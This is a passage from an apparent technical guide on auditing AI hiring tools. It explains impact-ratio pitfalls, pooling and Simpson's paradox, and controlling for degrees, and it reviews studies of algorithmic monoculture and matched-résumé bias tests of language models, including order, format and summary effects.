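The scoring rate that New York City's Local Law 144 uses, the share of a group scoring above the median, can mislead when two groups have the same average score but a different spread. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, but one group's standard deviation is 0.8 times the other's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only people who score above the cutoff for the top 5% of the group with the wider spread, about 2% of the other group qualifies, and the ratio is 0.40. This could happen to applicants with unusual résumés if the parser extracts little from their résumés and the model gives most of them a middling score.

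Coarse scores cause a different problem, because many candidates can tie at the median. If 10 of 100 candidates score 5, 60 score 4 and 30 score lower, the median is 4, with 10 candidates above it and 70 at or above it. Anzenberg and colleagues, the Eightfold employees who compared their company's Match Score with nine language models, counted scores at or above the median as passes. As a result, their "median" cutoff passed between 45% and 79% of each group they reported in detail. It passed about 68% of both men and women for GPT-4o, but 56% of men and 52% of women for Llama 4 Maverick. Impact ratios tend to be closer to 1 when a tool passes more people, so the cutoff may explain some of the difference between these two models' ratios.

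The comparison still favors Match Score at the study's cutoffs. For groups defined by both race and sex, the lowest ratio was 0.906 for Match Score and between 0.603 and 0.773 for the language models. Match Score also predicted better which candidates would reach an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, with an AUC of 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language models. The study concluded that a tool can be both accurate and fair. But its candidates came from Eightfold's own data, and if recruiters saw Match Score when they made those decisions, it had an advantage in predicting them.

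The detailed results also show why missing demographic data matter. Match Score passed at least 62.4% of the men in every racial group listed, but only 59.9% of men overall. The men who gave no race must therefore have passed less often, and the ratios by race leave them out.

An auditor who has the scores and cutoffs can avoid most of these problems by calculating the ratio at the cutoff the employer used for each job. If recruiters worked down a ranked list, the cutoff is the score of the last application they opened. Plotting the ratio at every possible cutoff also shows whether a small change would make the disparity much larger.

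### Pooling different jobs

Suppose an employer uses one tool for both warehouse and finance jobs.

| Job | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 560 of 800 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.86 |
| Finance | 60 of 200 (30%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.87 |

In the pooled figures, the tool passes the four-fifths rule and appears to favor Black applicants slightly. In finance, however, it selects them at 0.60 times the white rate (z ≈ −4.9). At the white rate, 40 more Black applicants would have advanced.

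Part of the reason is that the two jobs' disparities run in opposite directions. But pooling can hide a disparity even when both run in the same direction. If the tool had passed 300 of the 400 white warehouse applicants, Black applicants would have had the lower rate in both jobs (70% against 75%, and 30% against 50%). Their pooled rate would still have been higher, at 62% against 60%, because most of them applied for the warehouse job, which had the higher pass rate. This effect is called Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job, if one group mostly applies for jobs where the tool rejects nearly everyone.

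Small jobs often have too few applicants to test separately. The Mantel–Haenszel test combines jobs without mixing their pass rates. For each job, the auditor calculates how many Black applicants would have passed at the job's overall rate, subtracts that from the number who did, and adds up the differences. In the Simpson's paradox version, 13 fewer Black applicants than expected passed in the warehouse and 30 fewer in finance. The resulting z is −4.5, so the test detects a shortfall that did not appear in the pooled pass rates.

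In the original version, however, the warehouse has 27 more than expected and finance has 30 fewer, so the total is only −3 and z is −0.3. The combined test corrects for differences in which jobs people applied to, but disparities in opposite directions still cancel. Auditors should therefore use it to supplement the results for each job.

An audit should treat two vacancies as the same job only if they use the same model, rules and cutoff. A customer service role in Ohio and one in Texas should count as separate jobs if only the Texas office requires a degree.

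### When controlling for a degree hides the disparity

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants for one job, 500 are in group A and 500 in group B. In each group, the tool passes half of the applicants with degrees and a tenth of those without.

| Credential | Group A who pass | Group B who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 175 of 350 (50%) | 125 of 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| No degree | 15 of 150 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) | 1.00 |
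| Everyone | 190 of 500 (38%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.79 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule, and the z-value of −2.7 makes chance an unlikely explanation. Yet among applicants with the same credentials, the ratio is exactly 1. A regression that predicts selection from group and degree would show no group effect, and a vendor could truthfully report that its tool treats equally qualified people the same.

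Comparing only applicants with the same degree status removes the disparity because it comes entirely from the difference in degrees. Having a degree raises the pass rate by 40 percentage points, and the share of graduates is 20 points lower in group B. Multiplying these (0.20 × 0.40) gives 8 points, the whole gap between the groups' pass rates of 38% and 30%.

Splitting the warehouse and finance figures by job corrected a misleading result, because applicants chose which job to apply for and the employer filled each job separately. Splitting these figures by degree is misleading, however, because the preference for degrees is part of the screening, and the audit is supposed to measure its effect.

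Controlling for the degree is proper when the auditor wants to isolate another part of the process. Suppose the tool passed only 40% of group B's graduates, with everything else unchanged. Group B's rate would fall to 25%, and the gap would grow to 13 points. The difference in degrees would still account for 8 of these, and treating graduates of the two groups differently would account for the other 5. In a case like *Mobley v. Workday*, that split could help separate the effect of an employer's degree preference from that of the vendor's scoring. The control also suits a test for intentional discrimination, which compares people who differ only in the protected characteristic.

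Controlling for a credential is also proper when the job requires it. An audit of hiring for a nursing job, for example, can leave applicants without a nursing license out of the selection rates. But for most degree requirements, the employer has to prove that the job needs the degree, and an audit that controls for the degree from the start assumes that it does. The safest course is to publish the selection-rate ratio for all applicants first and the controlled ratio beside it, with the reason for the control.

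Controlling for anything the screening process produced, such as the parser's count of "years of relevant experience" or a past recruiter's rating, can also hide bias. If the parser credits women with less experience than they have, controlling for that count will hide the error. An auditor can control for a degree without realizing it by analyzing only applicants who reached the scoring model, if the form had already rejected everyone without one.

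The comparison between groups A and B doesn't measure how the tool treats people without degrees, so an audit also needs the ratio of their pass rate to that of graduates. Here the tool passed 40 of the 400 applicants without degrees and 300 of the 600 graduates, a ratio of 0.20 with a z-value of about −13.

### What position-level analysis found at pymetrics

The largest test of how much pooling data hides is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It analyzed about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games instead of résumés. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

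Applicants screened by pymetrics play 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, a position's model recommends 58.2% of applicants, and employers rarely consider the rest.

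Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No group's ratio fell below four-fifths (0.8). Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant on a z-test. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

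| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Group's applications to the positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 39,986 (25.9%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 2,081 (1.6%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 5,232 (0.8%) |

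After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, about one in ten of the tested positions had adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. The share was 16.7% in computer and mathematical jobs and 3.1% in sales jobs. Even grouping positions by broad occupation hid nearly all of this. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation where any group's combined ratio fell below 0.8. Adverse impact by sex alone was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one.

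Two different figures of about 40,000 have circulated. Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (2026) counts the applications that Black people sent to positions with adverse impact against them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) counts the additional Black and Asian applications that would have advanced if the models had recommended those groups at the top group's rate. Only 11,513 of these came from Black applicants. Lichtenberg also called the results discriminatory outcomes, which overstates the evidence, because adverse impact is lawful if the employer can justify the practice. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

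The vendor's own researchers had studied 60 job models and about 400,000 candidates and reached a more reassuring conclusion, that building models to limit disparate impact works. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones, but the ratios varied between jobs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios roughly followed a bell curve, about a tenth would be below 0.8, close to what the later study found. The two sets of figures are compatible, so the disagreement is mostly about whether an average is enough.

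The vendor also says that it tests each model against the four-fifths rule before use and retrains it if necessary. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, examined this process from outside. A model can pass such a test and still produce a disparity later if a position's applicants differ from the people in the test data. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, Sarah Bana guessed that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone in poverty may see risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. Bana added that the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse, and stressed that the study has no causal evidence.

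The study has other limits. Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants, so bounds of the kind Gerchick and colleagues calculated would be wide. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, mainly because they could not test many of the positions. They also applied a US standard to applicants from around the world, although US law may not cover some of the positions. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, but more than half gave no country. Some employers divide the recommended applicants into tiers, and those that interview only the top tier could have a larger disparity than the study measured.

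The study's data can't show how selection varied by credential, because they include game results, scores, job details and some demographic information, but no education or work history. A screen that ignores résumés might help someone like the army sergeant, whose missing degree and two years of caregiving would not appear in her game results. But it might hurt her if the employer has hired only graduates for the role, because the model learns to recognize people who play the way those graduates do. An employer could find out whether the screen helps or hurts such applicants by matching its own application records to the recommendations. It would also have to check whether its application form had turned people away before they reached the games.

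### Rejection by every employer

An employer's own data cannot show whether the people it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Because many employers use pymetrics and each applicant has a single ID, Bommasani and colleagues could measure systemic rejection, which occurs when a person is rejected for every position they apply to. Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% every time. Among the 522 who applied to ten, they rejected 4%, or about 21 people, every time. Most accounts of the study include the 4% figure, despite its much smaller sample.

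Even if the decisions were independent, some applicants would be rejected by every position they applied to. The chance of this would be the product of the separate rejection rates, or about 3% for four positions at the average rate of 41.8% (0.418⁴). The researchers did this calculation with each position's own rate, and the observed rate of rejection by all positions was higher for every number of applications.

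Occasionally the cause was that two companies used the same model. This was true of 42 models, but few applicants applied to both companies that shared one. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days.

But the independence baseline ignores differences in ability among applicants. Suppose half of all applicants have an 80% chance of passing any screen, the other half have a 40% chance, and every employer uses unrelated software. Of the people who applied to four employers, 6.6% would be rejected by all of them, compared with 2.6% if everyone had the average 60% chance. Some of the excess at pymetrics could therefore reflect differences in how well people suit the jobs, which the researchers acknowledge they had no way to measure. They found no excess in data from a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which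 sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. But that experiment made its résumés about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences that would cause repeated rejection.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 models, which no human screening process could do. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. They then simulated people applying more widely, but only to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had originally applied to. These people would have to apply to 25 positions to bring their chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

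These findings concern what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers use the same or similar algorithms. Bana told Smith that these algorithms can also be simple rules, such as requiring a degree or three years of experience. A degree rule can create a far stronger monoculture than a model does. Suppose 40% of applicants have no degree, and ten employers all require one and pass half of the graduates. Each employer selects 30% of applicants, so if their decisions were independent, 2.8% of people would fail all ten times (0.7¹⁰). In fact, just over 40% would, including everyone without a degree, whether the employers use one vendor or ten. If only five of the employers had the rule and the others passed half of all applicants, the figure would be 1.3%.

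In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether monoculture is harmful, arguing that it need not leave more people without jobs. If two employers both rank three candidates A, B and C, in that order, the first hires A and the second hires B, whom the first rejected. If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a ranking doesn't change how many people go without a job. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that passing an automated screen is worth little to someone who doesn't then get the job, and that bias in one shared algorithm may be easier to find and fix.

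Their argument about the total is convincing, but it doesn't establish who goes without a job, which is what an audit of non-traditional applicants needs to find out. They show that shared and separate algorithms are equally likely to exclude a particular group if nothing is known about the algorithms. But an auditor often does know something, such as that the employers' rules all reject people without degrees. Their case for relying on the market also assumes that an employer will move down its list to fill the job, whereas a knockout rule removes people from the list.

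Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to an objection about information. A single algorithm tends to favor familiar kinds of candidates over new kinds it has less evidence about, so employers learn little about the new ones. Several different algorithms would explore more. A combination of many algorithms could do as well or better, though they doubt that employers could easily build one. The objection applies to people with unusual careers, because employers have little evidence about them.

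Screening tools from different vendors may make similar choices. For *Monocultural Biases* (2026), Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona tested ten open-weight language models from ten developers. In each test, a model chose between two synthetic candidates for a vacancy in one of 76 occupations, and the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age. They compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, which the developer had trained further to follow instructions. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

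The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates and the post-trained models 17.3%. If each model had decided by coin toss, the figure would be about 1%. Most of the increase came from growing agreement among the models about qualifications such as skills and job titles. That may be good judgment, as the researchers say, but it still puts the same people at a disadvantage with every model. Agreement about demographic traits grew by less, and its main effect was on age. The post-trained models excluded about 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, though the two groups had the same qualifications apart from graduation year.

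All the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and they read structured profiles instead of full résumés, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial tools. Every profile had a bachelor's degree, so the experiment did not test how the models would treat someone without one. Because the researchers signaled age by graduation year, an older applicant who finished college late might avoid the age penalty.

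Vendors could measure the effect of credentials themselves. A vendor could run past applicants with and without degrees through every model it has sold, as pymetrics did with its sample, and compare the share of each group that no model recommends. Adding each employer's knockout rules to the run would separate rejections by the models from rejections by the application forms.

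## Testing with matched résumés

Few vendors would run past applicants through their models for an outsider, and few employers would share their records. An auditor without either kind of help can use invented applicants. A matched-résumé test submits résumés that are identical except for one feature, such as the name, and compares the outcomes. If the outcomes differ consistently, that feature caused the difference.

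Economists developed matched-résumé testing to study human recruiters. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés sent to employers in Boston and Chicago got 50% more callbacks under distinctively white names than under distinctively Black ones. Someone auditing software can use such résumés in three ways. Applying to live job advertisements tests the whole process, including the people in it, but it wastes recruiters' time and gives only one answer per application. The auditor can also get a trial account from a vendor, post an imaginary job and apply for it. The cheapest option is to give a language model the résumé and the job description directly, which can be repeated tens of thousands of times. Most of the recent evidence comes from this last option, which leaves out everything a vendor builds around the model.

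### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with real job postings, which for a single employer are its current vacancies. For a wider test, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) drew 6,007 entry-level US postings in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and matched the mix of firms to that of an earlier field experiment.

The next step is to prepare base résumés, which should be borderline for the job, unlike the strong ones that most of Chen and Xiao's models always passed. A pilot of a few hundred résumés will show what level of qualification the tool passes about half the time. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications for each of 14 jobs in India, then made variants that lacked up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Fifteen people who worked in those fields judged which résumé in each pair was stronger, and on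 average they agreed with the intended order 81% of the time.

Then the auditor changes one feature. If it is the name, each group needs many names, because a single name also suggests an age, a social class and perhaps a region. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, used at least 670 different full names for each group. They also ran a script that rejected any set of résumés with unintended differences. This check is worth copying, since a stray change in wording can produce a difference in results that looks like bias.

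A credential is harder than a name to change without changing anything else. Suppose the auditor adds a bachelor's degree to the résumé of the army sergeant applying to be a data analyst. Four years at college would shorten her service or make her older, so the two versions would also differ in experience or age. A degree earned part-time during her service avoids this because the other dates stay the same. The added line also makes the résumé longer, which can affect the result. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with an extra section on activities and the same résumé without it, the models chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The auditor can measure how much of the difference comes from length alone by testing a third version with neutral text in place of the degree.

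It also helps to check that the tool notices the change. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each version was meant to suggest. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but they recognized only 48% of the Native American ones. If a tool treats two versions alike because it missed the cue, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat a real applicant whose background is obvious.

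Finally, the auditor submits every version more than once and in random order, so that a software update halfway through does not affect one group more than another. Repetition matters because identical résumés can get different scores. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a test in early 2026 that sent identical CVs to identical job listings on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. Talenteria's scores for a legal officer job ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. An auditor who had submitted each version only once, under two different names, could have mistaken that variation for discrimination. Talenteria says it has since changed its models and scoring. Setting a language model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero reduces this variation but does not always remove it, so Roy and colleagues still made 20 calls for each résumé.

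### Comparing the pairs and choosing a sample size

Only discordant pairs, in which the tool passes one résumé and rejects the other, provide evidence of bias. Gao and colleagues gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs each, with a white-associated name on one résumé and a Black-associated name on the other. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, passed only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap in pass rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

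McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of discordant pairs, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

McNemar's statistic, with continuity correction, is 509²/1,396, or about 186. A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool treated the two groups alike. If the discordant pairs split nine to three, the statistic would be only 2.1, and the auditor could not rule out chance. With so few discordant pairs, an exact binomial test is safer.

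The same counts give the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small gap *g* at the usual 5% level, the number of pairs needed is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.84 × *D* / *g*²

where *D* is the share of pairs that are discordant. In GPT-3.5-turbo's case *D* was 5.8%, so detecting a gap of one percentage point would take about 4,500 pairs. If the auditor had instead compared two unrelated sets of résumés, and the tool passed half of each, the same gap would have taken about 39,000 résumés per set. This saving is the main reason to use matched pairs.

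*D* varies widely between tools. In the same audit it was 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B and 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, so auditors should first estimate it in a pilot. A tool that gives erratic answers has a high *D*, and the auditor needs more pairs to detect any bias.

Sending several pairs to one posting also gives less information than sending the same number to different postings. If the auditor sends *m* pairs to each posting and their results have a correlation of ρ, *n* must be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.2, *n* rises from 4,500 pairs to about 7,300, spread over roughly 1,800 postings. Gao and colleagues, who also used four pairs per posting, accounted for this correlation by resampling whole postings when they calculated their confidence intervals. An employer with one vacancy cannot spread its pairs across postings, so its result describes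 only that vacancy.

### Varying a credential and a name together

Most published tests change the name on a résumé with ordinary credentials. That cannot show whether a tool treats people without credentials differently depending on their race or sex, a question that bears on both non-traditional applicants and protected groups. To find out, the auditor makes four versions of each base résumé, combining two names with and without a degree. Suppose the tool passes these shares of each version:

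| | White-associated name | Black-associated name | Gap between names |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Without a degree | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Penalty for no degree | 20 points | 30 points | 10 points |

An auditor who varied only the names on résumés with degrees would find no gap. One who varied only the degree, using white-associated names, would find a penalty of 20 points for lacking a degree and miss the 30-point penalty for Black-named candidates. The interaction is the difference between the two penalties, 10 points, and is the same whether the auditor subtracts along the rows or down the columns first.

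The interaction is harder to measure than either effect alone because it combines the noise of two comparisons. If 5.8% of pairs are discordant in each row, detecting an interaction of one percentage point would take about 9,100 base résumés and 36,400 calls. Detecting a simple name gap of the same size would take half as many base résumés.

The auditor should also decide in advance whether to compare differences or ratios. If the pass rates for two names were 60% and 48% with a degree and 30% and 24% without, the gap between the names would shrink from 12 points to 6, but the ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. Publishing all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

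Keita and colleagues used this design for another purpose. In their main experiment, the men's and women's versions differed in both the name line and the descriptive words (a "technical" professional versus an "understanding" one), so they could not tell which had caused a difference in the salaries the models suggested. They then crossed the two in 300 résumés, giving some men's names the women's wording and some women's names the men's. An auditor checking for bias against non-traditional applicants needs the same test, but with the degree varied instead of the wording.

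There are reasons to expect interactions. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* found that leading models favored women but disadvantaged Black men, so separate results for sex and race would have described neither group well. Roy and colleagues came closer to the credential question by accident. They compared résumés bearing surnames linked to castes and tribes that India's constitution protects with résumés bearing other Indian surnames, and found no significant difference overall. But GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname was on the protected list, and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score, 85, on the baseline résumé. When two required qualifications were missing, it scored Nadar 55 and Duraisamy 78. The researchers picked out this case after seeing the results, and other cases went the other way, so it could easily be noise. It does suggest looking at résumés with missing qualifications, since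 a model's scores may have more room to vary when the qualifications no longer settle the question.

### The human baseline

After the early name experiments and before the tests of language models, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters ran the field experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison. They sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 companies, far more than the early experiments did. Recruiters might notice closely matched résumés, so researchers usually vary the wording and assign the names at random.

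Distinctively Black names lowered the chance that an employer would contact the applicant by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a gap of 1.6 points, which is adjusted for differences between employers and occupations. They conclude that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points was larger than the human one, but it is about the same as the unadjusted gap. Some of these companies also probably filtered applications with software, so the baseline is not purely human.

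Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gap between men and women, but some companies clearly favored men and others favored women.

Gaps in percentage points also need converting to ratios before they can be compared with the four-fifths rule. A gap of *g* points breaks the rule when the higher pass rate is below 5*g* percent, so a gap of 2.1 points would break it only for a job where fewer than about one in ten of the favored group pass.

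### Names, race and sex in language models

The first matched tests of résumé-screening language models to attract wide attention came in 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes a simulation in which three models retrieved the résumés that best matched a job. The models favored women's names in only 11.1% of cases. All three were embedding models, which do not answer questions.

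Gao and colleagues asked their fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The models came from eight developers and dated from May 2023 to April 2026. The table gives the gaps for five of them. A positive number means the model favored white-associated or men's names.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
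| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 (not significant after correction) |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 (not significant after correction) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

No model released since 2024 significantly favored white-associated names. Seven favored Black-associated names even after a correction for multiple tests, with the largest gap, 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favored women, with the largest gap, 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku.

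Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across model generations and suggest that developers' later training pushed the models away from the patterns in their original data. The evidence for the newer models is strong because it covers so many developers and pairs, but the evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. The direction may not be stable either. OpenAI's models went from favoring white-associated names to favoring Black-associated ones and then to no detectable gap in under three years, so an audit of one version is poor evidence about the next.

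The result also depends on what the auditor asks for. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert in human resources. The average estimate was higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. This held under 48 ways of analyzing the data.

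Part of the gap came from the names, honorifics and pronouns, and part from the descriptive words. With the wording held fixed, a man's name line raised the estimate by $911 to $1,208 for three of the four models in the recruiter role, and the fourth showed no significant effect. In the senior role, only one model showed a significant effect. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. An auditor who changes the descriptive words but not the names could therefore find "gender bias" that is partly a reaction to words like "leader", which an employer might defend as relevant to the job.

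A model can favor women when it screens résumés and men when it estimates salaries. Most of the newer models in one of the two studies favored women at the first screen, while the models in the other estimated higher salaries for men. DeepSeek's models did both, although the two studies used different versions. An audit that measures only the pass rate would miss bias in the salary estimates.

Occupation explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, tested 35,280 résumés written by six language models for 98 occupations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but the models penalized women in mostly male occupations and men in mostly female ones. In SMC España's *El uso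 de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, said this may be why earlier studies disagreed.

Most of the differences were small. In the most segregated occupations, the scores differed by about 2.7%. But where fewer than 10% of workers are women, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen. By the conversion above, that gap breaks the four-fifths rule whenever fewer than 24% of men pass. The experiment used English-language résumés and the US labor market, and did not follow real job searches. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), who used synthetic data to study gender bias in automated CV screening, also conclude that fairness has to be assessed in each context.

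A test's average gap therefore depends on which jobs the auditor picks. Suppose women are four points behind men in male-dominated jobs and four points ahead in female-dominated ones. A sample with equal numbers of each would show no gap, and one with three female-dominated jobs for every male-dominated one would show women two points ahead. Gao and colleagues chose postings with titles such as "coordinator" and "assistant". Some of the advantage they found for women could come from the mix of jobs, but they reported a single gap per model, which isn't enough to tell. Auditors should report results for each occupation separately, for the same reason they should report each position separately when they have applicant records.

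### When the format produces the result

Asking a model to choose between two equal candidates is a common way to test for bias, but forcing a choice can itself create a disparity. Chen and Xiao compared instructions that forbade, allowed or encouraged ties. When ties were forbidden, the ratio of selection rates between minority and Anglo candidates was 0.39, far below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

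Forcing a model to choose between two candidates exaggerates small preferences. If the model rates them almost equally but slightly favors whoever comes first or has the longer résumé, that candidate gets the job and the other gets nothing. In a contest between two people, a split of 72 to 28 gives a ratio of 0.39, and a split of 56 to 44 already falls below 0.8. These ratios are not comparable to those from a screen that can pass both candidates.

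Forced choices are still informative when the real tool has to rank people. An employer that interviews the top ten of a thousand applicants has to break ties, and a bias that appears only among near-equals can decide who gets an interview. The test should therefore use the same format as the tool. A test of a pass/fail screen should allow both candidates to pass, and a test of a ranking should use a realistic list.

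The order in which résumés appear is a separate source of bias, and its direction varies. In Chen and Xiao's forced choices, the models overwhelmingly picked the candidate presented first. Roy and colleagues found the reverse in four other models, which picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those two models picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When asked for the best of four, the models picked the strongest résumé most often when it came last. Rozado (2026) also studied order effects alongside gender bias in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*.

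The auditor can't know the direction of the order effect in advance, so they should show every pair in both orders and average the results. If the model changes its answer when the order changes, the auditor should usually read this as no preference. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 possible orders of four candidates.

The type of answer requested also affects how well an audit detects differences between résumés. In a comparison of six types, including yes/no decisions, grades from 1 to 5, scores out of 100 and checklists of qualifications, scores out of 100 were the most sensitive to real differences in qualifications and yes/no decisions the least. For a backend software engineer, MiniMax-M3 gave the baseline résumé an average score of 72.0, a version without three required qualifications 59.5, and a version with three extra qualifications 81.2. When asked for a yes/no decision, it answered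 "shortlist" for all three every time, so a yes/no audit would have shown no effect from these qualifications. A finding of no bias in yes/no answers, such as that of Gao and colleagues for GPT-5.4-mini, is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding in scores.

Scores also have a weakness, because models use the scale differently. The cutoff that best reproduced a model's yes/no decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An auditor who applied one cutoff to every model would partly be measuring how generously each one scores.

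### Instability from résumé summaries

Many tools now have a language model summarize each résumé before anyone scores it, and the summary can vary in ways that a matched test of the final decision would miss. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) produced almost a million summaries of about 1,000 synthetic résumés, using names that suggested eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that judged how well the applicant fit the job. The factual sentences stayed nearly the same whatever the name, but the judgment varied more, with most of the variation in a minority of cases.

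The researchers then had two models score each applicant from the original résumé, the judging sentence alone or the whole summary. When the models read the original résumé, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the judging sentence, this gap almost vanished, but individual applicants' results became less predictable. To measure this unpredictability, the researchers compared all 28 pairs of the eight names for each résumé and counted how often one name passed, by scoring at least 6 out of 10, and the other did not. If six of the eight names pass, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs disagree. The rate of disagreement rose from 5.6% to 8.8% for one model and from 2.9% to 10.2% for the other.

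With the second method, a particular applicant may pass under one name and fail under another, but comparing group averages would not reveal this because no group loses overall. Employers rarely use the judging sentence alone, and with the whole summary the disagreement rate was 4.4% for both models, about the same as for the original résumé. But among the tenth of résumés whose judging sentences varied most, scores based on the whole summary differed by two points or more in 15.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for scores based on the résumé.

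Names may not cause most of the large differences in output. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each version twice under the same name to measure how much the output varied by chance. Between 72% and 88% of the large differences between names occurred on résumés that also had large differences between two runs with the same name. An auditor can therefore find most of these unstable cases by running each résumé twice, without guessing anyone's race. Résumés that listed more jobs were more likely to be unstable, and in most tests so were résumés that matched the job less closely. Both traits are common among career changers, who may therefore face more random decisions than other applicants, even from a tool with no bias against them.

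### What a matched test leaves out

A matched test measures how a tool treats two people with the same qualifications, but real applicants' qualifications differ. If a tool strongly favors degrees and ignores names, a name test will find no gap, even if many more people in one group lack degrees. A name test therefore mostly measures disparate treatment rather than disparate impact.

An auditor can partly connect the two by multiplying the effect of a degree in a credential test by the difference in the share of degree holders between two groups of likely applicants, the same calculation that explained the gap between groups A and B. The result describes a hypothetical applicant pool and has all the problems of workforce statistics. Borderline résumés make a test more sensitive, but they also make its gaps larger than they would be among typical applicants, many of whom would pass or fail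 under any name.

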